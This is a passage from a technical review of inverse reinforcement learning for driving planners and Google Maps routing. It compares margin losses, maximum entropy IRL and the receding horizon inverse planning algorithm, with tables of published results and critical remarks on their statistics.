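Sampling also weakens the computational argument for margin losses. Maximum entropy IRL takes a lot of computation because it sums over every path, but summing over a fixed list of candidates takes about as much work as finding the best one. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) accordingly replaced the margin loss of Zeng and colleagues with the maximum entropy likelihood over a fixed set of template trajectories.

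Margin losses are still used. *QuAD* (2024) trains its cost weights with one, using distance and collisions as the margin. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) also use a margin loss in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*. Their network assigns costs to 512 sampled trajectories instead of to every cell of a map, and training averages the 32 worst violations. This average can be much smaller than the worst violation, which weakens the bound again, but each training step corrects more of the costs.

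Abouelazm and colleagues compared several ranking losses in the same network. They tested on nuScenes, a public driving data set, and then, without retraining, on 2.58 hours of driving in Germany.

| Ranking loss | nuScenes: distance (m) | nuScenes: collisions | Germany: distance (m) | Germany: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from Zeng and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.33% | 2.29 | 0.84% |
| Adapted from ST-P3, a 2022 planner | 0.61 | 0.12% | 3.26 | 0.83% |
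| Their margin, distance only | 0.72 | 0.20% | 2.36 | 1.71% |
| Their margin, distance, collisions and leaving the road | 0.71 | 0.07% | 2.31 | 0.68% |

Adding safety terms to the distance margin cut collisions by more than half on both data sets, which agrees with the earlier result on traffic penalties. SparseDrive-S, which predicts trajectories directly and shares this planner's perception design, had a collision rate of 0.08% on nuScenes, nearly the same as the margin planner's, and 2.73% on the German roads. The margin planner therefore remains competitive, though its sampling and how it mixes trajectories may explain part of its advantage.

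Most other planners from 2026 use a different training method. *GGDriver* (2026), *PlanWAM* (2026) and *MORE* (2026) generate several candidate trajectories and minimise the distance between the human trajectory and the nearest candidate. If some drivers overtake a cyclist and others wait behind, separate candidates can represent the two responses, whereas a network with a single output would tend towards a useless average. A scoring network then learns to predict how each candidate performs on driving criteria such as collisions and progress. Its targets come from a simulator, a benchmark's evaluation code or, on one of *GGDriver*'s benchmarks, human ratings. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) trains only a scorer and leaves the candidate generator unchanged.

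*SparseDriveV2* (2026) and *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (2026) combine simulator scores with a soft form of imitation. In the latter, a diffusion model, which turns noisy trajectories into plausible ones step by step, refines the candidates. The target probability of a candidate at distance $d_k$ from the human trajectory is proportional to $e^{-d_k}$, so three candidates at distances of 0, 1 and 3 have targets of 71%, 26% and 3.5%. If the model's probabilities fall exponentially with cost, the best fit gives the second and third candidates costs exactly 1 and 3 higher than the first. A margin loss with the same distances would similarly require gaps of at least 1 and 3.

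Reinforcement learning is another alternative. *Vault* (2026) cites DiffusionDriveV2 and AutoVLA, which both use it, and *DriveZero* (2026) cites PlannerRFT, which uses it to fine-tune diffusion planners.

These papers are only a sample, but they suggest that only a minority of road-driving planners now use margin losses. A team with a good simulator can score every candidate directly, so it has less need to infer from demonstrations how bad the alternatives are. Benchmark results should be interpreted carefully, though, because several of these scorers are trained on the same measures later used to evaluate the planner.

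### Two hundred million road segments

A simulator can't score whole trips so easily, because the best route depends on what travellers prefer. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learned these preferences from trips people took with the app's navigation on. They treated each of the road network's about 200 million segments as a state. They trained on 110 million routes and validated on 10 million, all from a two-week period. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and covered about 100 segments. Features included predicted travel time, distance, road type and surface.

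Exact maximum entropy inference is slow on such a network because each destination needs its own soft dynamic programme. The programme starts with a value only at the destination, and each sweep over the map carries that value one segment farther.

As on grids, the sum over routes with loops becomes infinite if costs get too close to zero. Barnes and colleagues prove that the sum is finite only if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is below 1. This matrix has an entry $e^{-c}$ for each permitted move of cost $c$ between segments other than the destination, so low costs and extra exits both raise the eigenvalue. Barnes and colleagues had to choose starting values and learning rates carefully to avoid an infinite sum, which cannot occur in MMP.

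To make training feasible, they split the world into regions, each with its own cost function. They also merged segments that had only one exit and split junctions that had many. These two changes made training steps 2.7 times as fast, with almost no change in accuracy.

### Receding horizon inverse planning

Their new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), uses probabilities near the demonstrated route and a cheap planner farther away. For one trip and a horizon of $H$ steps, it works as follows:

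1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm to find $V^{(0)}(s)$, the lowest cost of reaching the destination from each state.
2. Apply the soft update $H$ times:
$$V^{(h)}(s)=-\log\sum_a e^{-(c(s,a)+V^{(h-1)}(s'))}.$$
3. Give each action a probability proportional to $e^{-(c(s,a)+V^{(H-1)}(s'))}$.
4. From every state on the demonstrated route, follow these probabilities for $H$ steps and then take the cheapest route.
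5. Compare the resulting visits with those that follow if the traveller's own action comes first, and use the differences to update the costs.

With $H=0$, there are no random steps. Let $M_t$ be the visits on the cheapest route from the demonstration's state number $t$, and $e_t$ the traveller's step from that state. For a trip of $T$ steps, the differences add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(e_t+M_{t+1}-M_t\big)=\mu_i-M_0 ,$$

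because the intermediate routes cancel and $M_T$ is zero at the destination. This is the demonstration minus the cheapest route, or the perceptron update. If the planner first subtracts the loss from the costs, $M_0$ becomes the loss-augmented plan $\mu_i^*$, and the result is MMP's update.

With $H=1$, RHIP becomes the action-based model from the taxi study, which Barnes and colleagues call Bayesian IRL. As $H$ grows, it approaches maximum entropy IRL. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, that road has a probability of one half with $H=1$. With $H=2$, the calculation includes the fork after that road, and the probability rises to two thirds, as in maximum entropy IRL. Forks beyond the horizon have no such effect, so near-duplicate routes that split far ahead don't distort the current choice.

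### How MMP compared

Barnes and colleagues compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas. They tried linear costs, a neural network, a separate correction for every road segment, and the network and corrections together. All started from a hand-tuned cost function of travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns. The MMP entry uses the LEARCH version. Each cell gives the percentage of test trips whose route the planner predicted exactly, first for cars and then for two-wheelers such as mopeds.

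| Method | Linear | Segment corrections | Neural | Neural and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMP | 42.4 / 46.9 | 48.5 / 52.3 | 42.4 / 47.8 | 46.8 / 52.2 |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2 / 49.3 | 49.0 / 53.8 | 46.2 / 49.7 | 49.9 / 55.5 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 / 49.1 | 49.2 / 54.0 | 45.4 / 49.6 | 50.1 / 54.9 |
| RHIP | 45.5 / 49.4 | 49.3 / 54.1 | 46.3 / 50.0 | 50.3 / 55.6 |

The fastest route matched 40.3% of car trips and 45.1% of two-wheeler trips, and the hand-tuned costs matched 42.7% and 44.8%.

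With the same type of cost function, MMP correctly predicted 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points fewer routes than maximum entropy IRL. The validation set had 360,000 routes, so even the 0.7-point gap is about six standard errors and can't be due to the choice of test routes. The result agrees with the Pittsburgh taxi study, but it is more informative here because Google Maps needs only the best route, not the probabilities that MMP doesn't provide.

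With linear costs, MMP did slightly worse on car trips than the hand-tuned costs it started from. The overlap between predicted and actual routes also fell, from 68.2% to 65.3%, while maximum entropy training raised it to 69.4%. One likely reason is that drivers chose different routes for the same journey. Even the best method matched only about half the trips, so many journeys may have no majority route, and margin training can then fail to find the most popular one. Barnes and colleagues also added a fixed cost to each segment for MMP, slightly larger than the margin, presumably to keep the augmented costs positive. This may have hurt MMP because it would penalise routes with many short segments.

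The type of cost function mattered more than the training objective. Segment corrections raised MMP's car accuracy by 6.1 points. Some fixed errors in the map, such as a road in Nottingham wrongly marked as private because of a gate that is almost never closed. But a correction applies to a single segment, so unlike a feature weight, it can't transfer to a new road.

RHIP's lead over the other probabilistic methods is far less certain. It beat the next best by 0.23 points for cars ($p=0.051$) and 0.18 points for two-wheelers ($p=0.122$). The study reports both gains as statistically significant, but neither p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold. The test is conservative because all the methods use the same routes, but it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

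RHIP's speed is a better reason to use it. With $H=10$, it trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL and was also the most accurate setting. Starting the ordinary maximum entropy calculation from Dijkstra's values reduced training time by only 16%. In principle, MMP needs less computation than either because it has no soft updates, but the study reports its speed only in a plot. In these results, a short probabilistic horizon recovers the accuracy that MMP loses and keeps much of the time saving.

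The worldwide RHIP model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It raised exact matches for cars from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The reported gain for two-wheelers, 24.1%, must come from the nine areas, because worldwide two-wheeler data were not available. No other IRL method was trained worldwide, so these gains can't be used to compare objectives.

After training, Google computes the cost of every segment in advance and answers each request with a fast graph search. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports "intuitive wins" in live experiments with users but gives no figures for them.

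All the data come from one company's routing problem, and privacy rules prevent their release, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The travellers were also using navigation, and some must have followed the suggested route. For those trips, an exact match partly measures agreement with Google's earlier route rankings rather than with the traveller's own preferences.
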